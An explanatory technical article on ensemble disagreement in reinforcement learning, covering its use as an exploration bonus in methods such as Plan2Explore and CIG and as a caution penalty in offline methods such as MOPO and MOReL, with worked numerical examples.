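# Ensemble disagreement as an exploration bonus and as a caution signal

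## What ensemble disagreement measures and how its sign changes behaviour

Ensemble disagreement is how much the predictions of several models trained on the same task differ for a given input. Wide disagreement suggests that the training data don't determine the answer. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, some researchers reward the program for going where its models disagree, while others penalise it for going there or have it pass the decision to a person.

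### The agent and its model of the world

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it observes a state, which describes its present situation, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a number that defines the agent's goal. For a delivery robot in an office building, the state includes its position and battery charge, and the actions are movements of its wheels. Its designers might give it a reward of 1 for each delivered parcel and subtract something for each collision. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

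Reward measures performance at the moment, while value measures it over the long run, a distinction that the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts at the centre of good action. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The robot therefore gains by taking the shorter corridor. An action also has a value, usually written Q(s, a), which is the same discounted total if the agent takes action a first and then follows its policy.

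The robot starts without knowing how the building behaves. It can learn a dynamics model, also called a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that plans with such a model. The agent runs many candidate action sequences through the model, adds up the predicted rewards for each, carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again from the resulting state. On a simulated running robot, it needed an eighth as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method without a dynamics model.

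A plan of this kind is only as good as the predictions it is based on. A neural network trained on few examples tends to fit them too closely and predict badly on other inputs. Training the network to output a variance along with its prediction does not solve the problem. Chua and colleagues point out that this variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. A single network therefore cannot reliably indicate when an input is unfamiliar, and ensembles are used to provide that warning.

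### How an ensemble learns, and where its members part

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task but differ in their starting weights or in the data they see. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts to reduce prediction error. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the standard recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They recommend five networks by default, each starting from its own random weights and training on the whole dataset in its own shuffled order.

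They also tried training each member on a bootstrap sample, a dataset of the original size drawn from the original with replacement, but this made the results worse. A bootstrap sample contains on average only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network has less to learn from. Researchers in reinforcement learning still use the bootstrap. Chua and colleagues resample the data for each of their five dynamics models, and Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, vary both the data and the starting weights, also with five members.

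Ensemble members are identical networks trained on nearly identical data, and they disagree where that data doesn't determine their predictions. Suppose the robot has driven one corridor a thousand times. Every member has to reproduce those outcomes, so the members make similar predictions there and, because networks generalise, in similar corridors too. Training doesn't fix their predictions for a basement the robot has never entered, so those predictions depend on each member's random starting point and the path that training took from it. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) explains more generally that many settings of the weights fit a finite dataset equally well. The predictions from these settings differ mostly where there were no data to fit, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) accordingly locates strong disagreement outside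 the training distribution.

For very wide networks the intuition becomes a formula, which Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, take as their starting point. With infinitely wide layers, infinitesimal training steps and a suitable choice of starting functions, the variance of an infinite ensemble at an input x is

variance(x) = Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

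Here X stands for the training inputs and Θ for the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are to the network, or roughly how far a training step on one moves the prediction for the other. The first term is the spread before any data arrive, and the second is how much the data reduce it. With a single training input x₁, the formula becomes Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, x₁)² / Θ(x₁, x₁). This is zero at x = x₁ and equals the full initial spread at an input with no similarity to x₁. In this idealised limit, disagreement depends on where the agent has been but not on the outcomes it observed, since those don't appear in the formula.

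In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured what small ensembles of finite networks capture on four classification tasks, including photographs, skin lesions and news articles. A model's prediction depends on both the data sample and the random seed of the training run. Resampling the data had only 0.21 to 0.55 times as large an effect as changing the seed. An ordinary ensemble varies only the seed, and it estimated the seed's effect well, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. It therefore captures most of the uncertainty that Jain and Bates set out to measure, though their theory assumes that the model class contains the truth, which they concede is doubtful for deep networks.

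Agreement among ensemble members is weaker evidence than disagreement, because members that learn nearly the same function can all be wrong together. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in graph neural networks.

### Disagreement about dynamics, reward and value

When the members are dynamics models, Pathak and colleagues compute disagreement as a variance. For a state s and an action a, they average the k predicted next states, take each member's squared distance from that average, and average the distances:

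disagreement(s, a) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

The calculation does not use the next state that actually follows, so an agent can compute its disagreement about an action before taking it, which it could not do with prediction error. This matters at least as much for caution as for exploration, because a warning about a staircase is of little use after the fall. The spread can also be summarised in other ways. MOReL, a method for learning from fixed datasets, uses the largest difference between any two members' mean predictions.

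Members can also disagree about reward. All five models may predict that the robot will roll into a meeting room but assign different penalties to the interruption. An ensemble can capture both kinds of disagreement by having each member predict the next state and the reward together, as in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023).

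Disagreement about value covers all of this and future steps as well. Luis and colleagues train a separate value function on the simulated experience from each dynamics model and compare the value functions. The usual measure is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which has the same units as the value.

Ensemble members can disagree widely about the next state but little about its value, or the other way round. Luis and colleagues first measured disagreement by applying the average value function to each member's predicted next state and taking the variance of the results. In many environments this variance was about 0.001, too small to train on comfortably, even where the individual value functions differed widely. The average value function could be nearly flat around the predicted states, so it gave them all almost the same value. They replaced the measure with the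 variance across the value functions themselves.

The opposite case arises when all members agree about the next step and differ about what comes later. To handle it, Luis and colleagues use a recursion of the same shape as the one for value:

U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ² × expected U(next state)

where u is the uncertainty that arises at the state itself and U the total. A familiar corridor that leads to the unexplored basement already carries part of the basement's uncertainty. An agent that looked only at its dynamics models' next-step predictions would see nothing unusual until it reached the door.

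### Lack of data and randomness in the world

A prediction can fail because data is missing or because the outcome is random. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates these two sources of uncertainty with an unfamiliar coin. After a handful of flips, a person cannot tell whether the coin is fair or slightly biased. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and a thousand flips would remove nearly all of it. Even someone certain that the coin is fair cannot predict the next flip, because the outcome is random. More flips do not reduce this second kind, called aleatoric uncertainty.

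Disagreement is meant to track the epistemic part. A network trained to minimise squared error on random outcomes learns to predict their mean. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, every member predicts about 0.5 after enough flips of a fair coin. The members then agree, even though each is off by about 0.5 on every flip. Pathak and colleagues preferred disagreement to prediction error because an agent rewarded for its errors would keep seeking out the coin forever.

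When each member outputs a variance as well as a mean, the two parts can stand side by side. The formula that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use to combine their networks rearranges into

total variance = average of the members' own variances + variance of the members' means

The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. For the well-studied fair coin, the first is 0.25 and the second is close to zero.

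*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the chosen model and context. For example, an observer who could measure the coin's speed and spin as it left the hand would count part of the randomness as missing information.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data removes. Its counterexample has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit J. All training data come from input 0, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to J. At input 1, the label is J. Uncertainty about that label is a lack of knowledge, but no number of further samples from input 0 would reduce it, while one sample from input 1 would remove it. Similarly, an agent that drives the same corridor again collects more of the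 same kind of data, and some of its uncertainty will go away only if it or somebody else collects data from a new place.

### The disagreement weight

An agent with an ensemble has two numbers for each available action, the mean of the predicted values and their disagreement. Luis and colleagues combine them in a form common to many methods, in which the agent chooses whatever maximises

mean value + λ × disagreement

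A positive disagreement weight λ makes the agent optimistic, so it acts as if one of the more favourable models that still fit the data were true. A negative λ makes it pessimistic, and at zero it ignores disagreement. Luis and colleagues use the same algorithm with a positive λ for exploration and a negative λ for learning from a fixed dataset, changing little else.

Suppose five members predict the values of three actions as follows. The standard deviations use a divisor of five, and the last three columns show the resulting scores.

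| Action | Predicted values | Mean | Standard deviation | λ = +1 | λ = 0 | λ = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5.0** |
| B | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 5 | 2.28 | **7.3** | 5.0 | −4.1 |
| C | 5.5, 6, 6, 6, 6.5 | 6 | 0.32 | 6.3 | **6.0** | 4.7 |

The predictions are the same in every column, but the agent's choice changes with λ. At λ = +1 it takes B, whose value might be as high as 8. At λ = 0 it takes C, which has the highest average. At λ = −4 it takes A, giving up one point of expected value to avoid a small disagreement about C.

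The size of λ matters as well as its sign. In this example, the agent picks B only when λ exceeds about 0.51, A only when λ is below about −3.16, and C in between. A mildly cautious agent and a mildly curious one would therefore both pick C.

The weight λ also can't be interpreted without knowing which measure of disagreement it multiplies. With variance instead of standard deviation, C would score 5.6 at λ = −4 and beat A. If the ensemble disagreed about the robot's next position, λ would also have to convert squared metres into units of reward, and a value that worked in one building might make the robot far too bold or too timid in another.

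Some methods do without an explicit weight. In *Quantile of Means*, Cassel and Rosenberg (2026) have the agent rank actions by a fixed quantile of the ensemble's value estimates, and prove that this explores efficiently in finite-horizon problems. Ranking the three actions by their highest prediction would select B, while ranking them by their lowest would select C, since its worst prediction of 5.5 is still above A's certain 5. Two cautious rules can therefore lead to different choices from the same five predictions.

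### From choosing questions to choosing actions

Steering a learner by disagreement is older than deep learning. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) studied a learner that can choose which examples a teacher labels. They trained a committee of students on the same data, picking each student at random from the rules that fit every label so far. The learner then asked the teacher to label an input that half of the committee classified as positive and half as negative.

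Their simplest case is the game of high-low. The teacher has a hidden number between 0 and 1, the learner names a number, and the teacher says whether it is too high or too low. The answers so far confine the hidden number to an interval, and each student's guess lies inside it. A question that splits a large committee evenly falls near the middle, so each reply cuts the interval roughly in half, and ten replies leave about a thousandth of the original range. Random questions do much worse because, as the interval shrinks, most of them land outside it, where the students already agree and the reply adds no information. The error then falls only in inverse proportion to the number of questions.

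Seung and colleagues studied toy problems in which some student could match the teacher perfectly. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) generalised the result, showing that the error falls exponentially even with a committee of two, as long as the information gained per question stays above some fixed positive amount.

Pathak and colleagues adapted their exploration method from this work, treating the dynamics models as students and the environment as the teacher. The analogy leaves out physical risk. The learner in high-low can safely ask about any number because asking about an input does not put the learner in it. A robot whose models disagree about a staircase can't look up the answer, but it can find out by driving onto the stairs. Its predictions are least able to keep it safe in the trial it would learn the most from.

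The conflict arises because wide disagreement among the members means both that the agent has something to learn and that its plans rest on guesses. The designer can add an exploration bonus to the reward, so that the agent seeks disagreement and collects the data it lacks. Or the designer can subtract a disagreement penalty from the reward, or count disagreement as a safety cost, so that the agent stays where its models are supported by data. A third option is to use disagreement to decide when to ask, as the original committee did. When disagreement passes some threshold, the agent hands the decision to a person or mentor who may know what will happen on the stairs.

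## The case for seeking disagreement

An agent cannot learn from a reward that it never finds. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel it brings up from the basement and nothing for anything else. Until the first delivery, every policy it tries earns zero, and random wheel movements are unlikely to produce a delivery. An exploration bonus gives the robot something to learn from in the meantime. Researchers call this bonus an intrinsic reward, because the agent computes it from its own models, and they call the task reward extrinsic.

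Pathak and colleagues argue for using ensemble disagreement as an exploration bonus because it is largest where new observations would change the models most. Once the agent has collected those observations, the models' predictions converge and the bonus fades. The designer therefore does not have to decide when, for example, a robot has seen enough of a corridor.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, extend this argument to a fully explored environment, where the ensemble members should make identical predictions and the bonus should be zero everywhere. In their method, Plan2Explore, the agent explores once with no extrinsic reward, and its designers can then use the resulting world model for several tasks they had not chosen beforehand.

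### From information gain to the spread of the means

Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model from making an observation, gives this argument a mathematical form. Sekar and colleagues treat the parameters w of the best dynamics model as unknown and express how much the next observation h would reveal about them as a difference between two entropies. Entropy, written H, measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome.

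information gain = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

With an ensemble, H(h | s, a) is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction and reflects all of the agent's uncertainty. H(h | w, s, a) is the average entropy of the individual members' predictions, which is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which member was right.

Suppose the robot has passed the lobby door hundreds of times and found it open half the time, at random. Every member gives it a 50% chance of being open. The robot has never seen the basement door, and half the members are certain it is open while the others are certain it is shut. The averaged prediction is 50% for both doors, with an entropy of one bit. Each member's own entropy is also one bit for the lobby door, so another look teaches the robot nothing, but it is zero for the basement door, so one look teaches the robot one bit.

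The members in Plan2Explore predict continuous quantities, the features that a neural network extracts from the next camera image. Each member outputs a mean, and Sekar and colleagues fix the variance around it at the same value for every member and every input. The entropy of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) depends only on its variance, so the average entropy of the members is constant and cannot affect which action scores highest. The ranking of actions therefore depends only on the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is greatest when the members' means lie far apart. This entropy has no formula that is convenient to maximise, so Sekar and colleagues use the variance of the means instead. Up to a constant factor, this is the disagreement that Pathak and colleagues reward.

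The last step is an approximation that gets worse when disagreement is large. An observation can at most tell the agent which of the ensemble's five members is right, which provides log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. Once the members' bell curves no longer overlap, the information gain has reached this limit, but the variance keeps growing with the square of the distance between them. An agent that maximises variance may therefore seek out the largest disagreement when a smaller one would give it just as much information.

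Fixing the variance also makes the measure of disagreement ignore how noisy the outcome is. If two members predict means of 0 and 1, the variance of the means is 0.25 regardless of the noise. If both predict a standard deviation of 0.1, a single observation almost always shows which of them is right, and the information gain is close to one bit. If both predict a standard deviation of 10, the gain is about 0.002 bits. The full difference between the entropies, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, captures this because it compares the members' whole predicted distributions. It is also positive when members agree on the mean and differ only about how noisy the outcome is, whereas the variance of the means is then zero.

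*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) groups disagreement with other ensemble methods that estimate information gain. One of these is Model-Based Active Exploration (MAX; Shyam et al., 2019), which the paper describes as somewhat more complex than plain disagreement.

### Training an agent on disagreement alone

In the method of Pathak and colleagues, the agent acts for a while and stores each step. The five dynamics models then train on bootstrap samples of the stored steps, learning to predict features of the next image, which generalises better than predicting its pixels. The variance of the models' predictions becomes the reward for each step. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of this reward, and the process repeats.

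Pathak and colleagues first tried this on Atari video games. They withheld the game score from the agent and used it only to judge how well the agent had explored. In most games the agent did as well as the best methods of the time or slightly better. A variant that rewarded the variance of the members' prediction errors did much worse. If one member places a robot a metre too far left and another places it a metre too far right, their errors are the same size even though their predictions are far apart.

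A disagreement bonus also does not depend on the next state, so the agent can compute how a small change in its action would change the bonus and adjust its policy directly. With a prediction-error bonus, the agent has to act and observe the next state, and it learns only by trial which actions earn a high bonus. Pathak and colleagues used the direct method for short horizons, because longer ones would require accurate predictions over many steps.

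They then put it on a real robot arm, which faced three objects on a table and chose among about 1.6 million combinations of position, angle, and pushing or grasping. After 700 training interactions, they tested the arm on new objects. It touched an object in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. The test included only 80 attempts per policy, and it doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement, because the prediction-error policy lacked both disagreement and the shortcut.

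### The noisy television

The standard argument against rewarding prediction error uses the example of a television that shows random pictures. Pathak and colleagues tested this case in a simulated maze with a television on the wall and a button that let the agent change the channel. No model can predict the next picture, so an agent rewarded for its errors can keep earning reward indefinitely by pressing the button. Some earlier methods ignored image changes that the agent had not caused, but that does not help here because the agent changes the channel itself.

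As with the coin flips, members that predict means can all learn to predict the average picture, and the bonus then disappears. Pathak and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits. In their toy environment, a 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Even after training converged, the prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In the maze, where the agent also received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, the two bonuses worked about equally well without the television, and disagreement worked better with it.

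Pathak and colleagues say this holds only if the agent has enough samples. If each member learns from a bootstrap sample of n independent outcomes with variance σ², the variance among the members' estimates of the mean will be roughly σ²/n. The bonus fades with more visits, but a source with a hundred times the variance needs a hundred times as many visits to fade to the same level, so a noisy television can hold an agent for a long time.

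Predictions can also fail to converge when the outcome is hard to learn. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, which move according to ordinary physics but are extremely difficult to predict. They use the example to argue against prediction error as an exploration bonus, but it would also count against disagreement if the ensemble members' predictions never converged.

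Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, compared several bonuses on tasks with distractors. In three grid-world puzzles, one useless action randomly changed the colour of the floor or an orb. Agents that relied on prediction error, or on how unusual a state looked, almost never solved these puzzles, while Plan2Explore and the paper's proposed method still solved them. Joseph and colleagues describe ensemble disagreement as immune to such noise by construction.

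One of their other tests doesn't fit that description. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, where an action recoloured the walls at random, Plan2Explore covered less of the maze than it did without the distractor. This is possibly because the ensemble members take the current image as input, so each new colouring is unfamiliar and they may disagree even about things unrelated to colour. The argument from means covers random outcomes that follow a familiar input, but a television also produces unfamiliar inputs. A planner can estimate noise separately and avoid it, but that estimate also has to be accurate on images the agent has never seen.

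### Planning for disagreement in imagination

An agent that learns only from bonuses it has already collected discovers that a room was new only after visiting it, when the room is less new. Sekar and colleagues call this retrospective novelty and designed Plan2Explore to seek places it expects to be new.

The agent begins with data from a few random episodes and then repeats four steps:

1. It trains a world model on all the data so far. The model compresses each camera image into a compact internal state and predicts how that state changes with the agent's actions.
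2. It trains an ensemble of five small networks on the same data. Each takes an internal state and an action and predicts the features of the next image.
3. It trains an exploration policy on imagined rollouts, which are sequences that the world model generates from a stored starting point. At every imagined step the ensemble's disagreement serves as the reward. A value function estimates how much disagreement lies further ahead.
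4. It runs this policy in the real environment and adds the new experience to its data.

The value function thus leads the delivery robot through a familiar lobby towards the basement. The world model has no data from the basement, so its predictions about it may be quite wrong. This matters little for exploration, because the robot goes there, observes the basement and corrects the model.

After exploration the designers supply a reward function. The agent uses it to label its stored data, learns to predict the reward and trains a new policy entirely in imagination. Sekar and colleagues call the result zero-shot performance, because the agent has had no practice at the task. They tested it on 20 simulated control tasks from camera images alone, with three random seeds per experiment. For comparison they ran Dreamer, the agent on which Plan2Explore builds, and gave it the task reward throughout.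 The scores after 3.5 million steps include these:

| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction error | Random actions | Dreamer, with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Hopper, hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Quadruped, walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |

Plan2Explore had the best average among the agents that received no task reward, and on the hopper it beat Dreamer. But its results varied widely across tasks. Random actions produced better data on four of the 20 tasks, and the four-legged walker learned little from disagreement.

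Planning ahead made a large difference. Sekar and colleagues tested a version of Plan2Explore that could plan only one step beyond its stored data. On eight tasks, after a million steps of exploration and 150,000 steps of practice, it averaged 259, compared with 644 for the full method. MAX averaged 210, but Sekar and colleagues had adapted it for images, whereas Shyam and colleagues designed it for low-dimensional states.

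Another test supports the claim that data from exploration can serve many tasks. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make the simulated cheetah run forward, then tested it on running backward and flipping in either direction. It did no better on these new tasks than random exploration, while Plan2Explore learned all four movements from a single dataset.

### Paying twice for the same gap

Joseph and colleagues object that Plan2Explore scores each step of an imagined rollout independently of the others. If the ensemble members disagree about one corridor junction, a plan that crosses it repeatedly collects the full bonus each time. One visit might resolve most of that uncertainty, and the plan could have used the remaining steps to explore another area where the members disagree.

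Information gain over a whole trajectory does not have this flaw. It splits into one term per step:

I(w; s₁, …, s_T | D) = Σₜ I(w; sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, D)

Here D is the stored data and I is the information gain about w. Each term counts only the information a step would add beyond the data and the plan's earlier steps. Plan2Explore accounts for D, because its ensemble has trained on it, but not for the earlier steps.

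Computing these terms exactly is not feasible for deep networks. Joseph and colleagues approximate them with a reward called Conditional Information Gain, or CIG. At each step they record how far each member's prediction lies from the ensemble average, and in which direction. If the members deviate in the same pattern at two steps, the steps probably reflect the same gap in knowledge. The reward is

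rₜ = log(disagreement at step t + noise − part that earlier steps explain)

where the noise term is an estimate of the ensemble's ordinary prediction error. Take a two-step plan with a disagreement of 1 at each step and a noise term of 0.1. If the two patterns of deviation are unrelated, the quantity inside the logarithm at the second step is 1.1. If they are identical, it drops to about 0.19. Plan2Explore would pay 1 for that step in either case.

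CIG is itself a loose approximation. With five members, the original formula hit the ceiling on information described above, so a single step could use up the whole reward. Joseph and colleagues simplified the formula to avoid this, and they acknowledge that the result is no longer a formal bound on information gain.

CIG had the best overall score in a comparison with six other bonuses on twelve tasks, with five runs of each combination and the same underlying agent throughout. In a grid world of seven connected rooms, it reached the goal about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. In a table-top scene with few things to discover, Plan2Explore reached full coverage first, which makes sense because there was little repetition for CIG to correct.

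Keller and colleagues obtained a different ranking when they tested 24 intrinsic rewards in a common framework. They judged each reward by how well an agent could use the resulting world model for later tasks. Averaged over nine settings, plain disagreement gained 19.8%, MAX 18.0% and CIG 10.7%. A simple prediction-error reward gained 17.7% and did especially well in an open-ended crafting game. Some rewards that use no ensemble did better than disagreement. Never Give Up, which combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime, gained 23.8%, and Proto-RL, which rewards visits to sparsely sampled states, gained 25.8%.

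The two studies measure different things. Joseph and colleagues counted solved puzzles and visited places during exploration, and half of their grid-world puzzles contained a distractor. Visiting more places does not necessarily produce a better model for a given task. Disagreement probably outperforms prediction error mainly in noisy environments, and correcting for repetition probably helps only when plans would otherwise repeat.

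### Adding the bonus to a task

A robot that already has a task can add the bonus to its ordinary reward. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, do this by choosing the policy that maximises

expected sum over the episode of (reward + λ × disagreement)

with a positive λ. To predict where a policy will lead, the agent uses only the mean of its models. Earlier optimistic methods searched for the best policy and the most favourable plausible model at the same time. That search is expensive, and in one comparison it took about three times as much computing.

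Sukhija and colleagues prove that the simpler rule is optimistic too. The mean model may underestimate a policy's return, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the model is along the policy's path. With a large enough λ, the bonus is at least as large as this error, so with high probability every policy's score is at least as high as its true return. The agent then picks the policy with the highest score. If that policy's return matches its score, it is at least as good as the best policy. If its return is lower, the policy must have passed through states where the model was uncertain, and the agent now has data from them.

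This implies a bound on regret, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with always following the best policy. For common classes of dynamics, regret grows roughly with the square root of N, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many episodes, the total loss is about ten times larger, so the average loss per episode falls to about a tenth.

The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth and belong to a known mathematical class, and that the model's uncertainty is calibrated. It covers Gaussian processes, which are statistical models whose uncertainty has an exact formula. Sukhija and colleagues used ensembles in their deep-learning experiments and tuned λ automatically, so the guarantee does not apply there unless the ensembles are also calibrated.

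Sukhija and colleagues trained a radio-controlled car to park by drifting, rewarding it only near the goal. With an exploration bonus, the car learned the manoeuvre in 20 real episodes. Without it, the car succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay at the starting point. The same thing happened in simulation when large movements carried a small penalty, because an agent that has never found the reward receives only the penalty for moving. The bonus made little difference on most image-based tasks without such obstacles.

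### Harm during exploration

The main objection to all of these methods is that the bonus does not account for harm. The variance of five predictions can be the same whether the members disagree about where a ball will roll or about how far the robot will fall. The bonus also shrinks only as data arrive, and on the stairs the robot collects those data by falling. After two falls the members may still disagree, in which case the robot still receives a bonus for returning to the stairs.

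In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) raise the same concern about cars, writing that seeking novelty alone can expose a car to more unsafe events without making it better at driving. They therefore let the car explore in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a crash does no real harm.

Their agent drove for 500,000 steps, about 14 hours of simulated time. Its only reward was the disagreement among eight networks. It had no brake and could slow down only by coasting. An episode ended when the car hit something, left the road or crossed a lane marking, and the simulator then placed the car at a random new starting point.

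Khanzada and Kwon next froze the exploration policy and tested it on fixed routes. It completed 76% of the runs in the town where it had trained and 73% in a town it had never seen. In the unfamiliar town, policies trained with the two other intrinsic rewards in the comparison completed 49% and 56%. After 10,000 further steps with a reward for avoiding collisions, the agent completed 95% of runs there, compared with 88% for an agent that had trained on that reward from the start.

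The car stayed in its lane even though it had no reward for safe driving, which is surprising. The resets probably explain part of this. A crash ended the episode and stopped the bonus, so the car could collect more by staying on the road. If so, the caution came from the rule for ending episodes, which people had written with safe driving in mind, and the bonus would not have produced it without such a rule.

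Khanzada and Kwon don't report how many collisions occurred during exploration, the number that would matter most to anyone who wanted to repeat the training on a real road. It can't be inferred from their success rates, which describe the finished policies and count crossed lane markings as well as crashes as failures. They tested transfer only from one simulated town to another and left real vehicles to future work.

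Researchers who have explored with real machines have relied on people to restore the scene and on hardware that can do little damage. Pathak and colleagues replaced the objects on the table by hand after every 100 interactions, or sooner if none were left in front of the arm. Sukhija and colleagues used a toy-sized car. Their regret bound for separate episodes also assumes that every episode can start afresh however badly the last one ended, which would no longer hold if the car broke beyond repair.

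## The case for avoiding disagreement

A bonus for disagreement is useful only if the agent can collect new data where its models disagree. In offline reinforcement learning it can't, because it has to learn a policy from a fixed dataset. The delivery robot's designers might have a year of logs from robots that people steered by hand, and want a policy that works on its first day in the building. If the logs contain no trips to the basement, any plan that goes through the basement rests on guesses that the robot can't test until it is making deliveries.

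### How a plan exploits its model's errors

An agent that plans with a learned model compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest predicted return. Each prediction is the true return plus some error, so a policy can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its return. The more policies the agent compares, the more likely it is that the top policy ranks first because of an error. An exploring agent finds such errors by acting on them, but an offline agent can't collect new data to correct the model, so it keeps the overestimated policy.

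Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain the effect with a bandit, a problem in which the agent makes one decision, choosing among several actions, and receives a noisy reward. An agent that picks the action with the best average in the data may pick it only because the data contain few trials of it. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the choice and the errors in the estimates.

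Suppose the log contains 400 records of one delivery route, whose true value is 1, and one record each of 20 other routes, whose true values are all 0. Every record includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 single records will be about 1.9 on average, and an agent that picks the route with the highest average will choose a worthless route about 97% of the time. If it first subtracts two standard errors from each average, it will choose a worthless route only about 4% of the time.

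Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) observed the same problem over longer horizons in *MOReL*. They trained policies for simulated robots inside a learned model, with no safeguard against its errors, and tracked how the policies performed in the true environment. On three of the four robots, performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, even though the model and the data had not changed. Before that point, the unguarded policies often did as well as the best offline methods that used no dynamics model, so the learned model was useful until the planner optimized too far against it.

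### A lower bound on the true return

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derive a penalty that guards against this. Let J(π) be the true return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its return in the learned model. Suppose the robot follows the model's dynamics for k steps and the real dynamics from then on. At k = 0 its return is J(π), and as k grows it approaches Ĵ(π). Moving one more step from reality to the model changes the return by the discounted value of

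G(s, a) = expected V(next state) in the model − expected V(next state) in reality

where V is the true value function of π. Adding up these changes over all steps gives the whole gap between the two returns:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ × expected discounted sum of G along the model's rollouts

The true return is therefore what the policy would earn in the model if its reward at each step were r − γG. The agent can't compute G, because it knows neither V nor the real dynamics, but it may be able to bound it. If every reward lies between −r_max and r_max, no value can exceed c = r_max/(1 − γ) in size, and G is at most c times the distance between the model's prediction and the real distribution of next states. If a term u(s, a) is at least as large as that distance everywhere, then, with λ = γc,

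J(π) ≥ expected discounted sum of (r − λu) in the model

The return under the penalised reward can't exceed the true return, so a policy does at least as well in reality as it does under the penalty. Yu and colleagues subtract the penalty, so their λ is positive and the disagreement weight is −λ.

The argument needs these assumptions:

1. The reward function is the same in the model and in reality, and the agent knows it.
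2. The robot starts from the same distribution of states in both, and the real dynamics are the ones that produced the data.
3. The value function of every policy belongs to a class for which c is known. Bounded rewards are enough. Assuming instead that values change smoothly with the state can give a smaller c, but Yu and colleagues say this is generally impossible to verify.
4. The term u bounds the model's error at every state and action, including those far from the data.

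*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and MOReL both rely on a known reward, and analyses a version of MOReL that learns the reward. The fourth assumption is much harder to satisfy, because it requires a reliable bound on the error exactly where the agent has no data to check the bound against.

If the planner also finds the best policy under the penalised reward, Yu and colleagues can say how good that policy is. Its true return is at least

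J(π) − 2λ × (expected discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model)

for every other policy π. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underrate π by up to λ times the sum, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. One choice of π is the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data. The model should be fairly accurate along its path, so the learned policy should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better.

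The λ in the proof is very conservative. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, c is 100 and λ is 99, so an error bound of only 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99 per step, which is almost the maximum reward. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues tune λ instead.

### From the bound to MOPO and MOReL

In practice, MOPO also uses a different penalty from the u in the proof. Each member of its ensemble predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and the penalty is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. Yu and colleagues wanted a penalty that covered randomness as well as lack of data, and they say theirs has no theoretical guarantee. Strictly speaking, it doesn't measure disagreement, whereas MOReL does, by taking the largest gap between two members' mean predictions.

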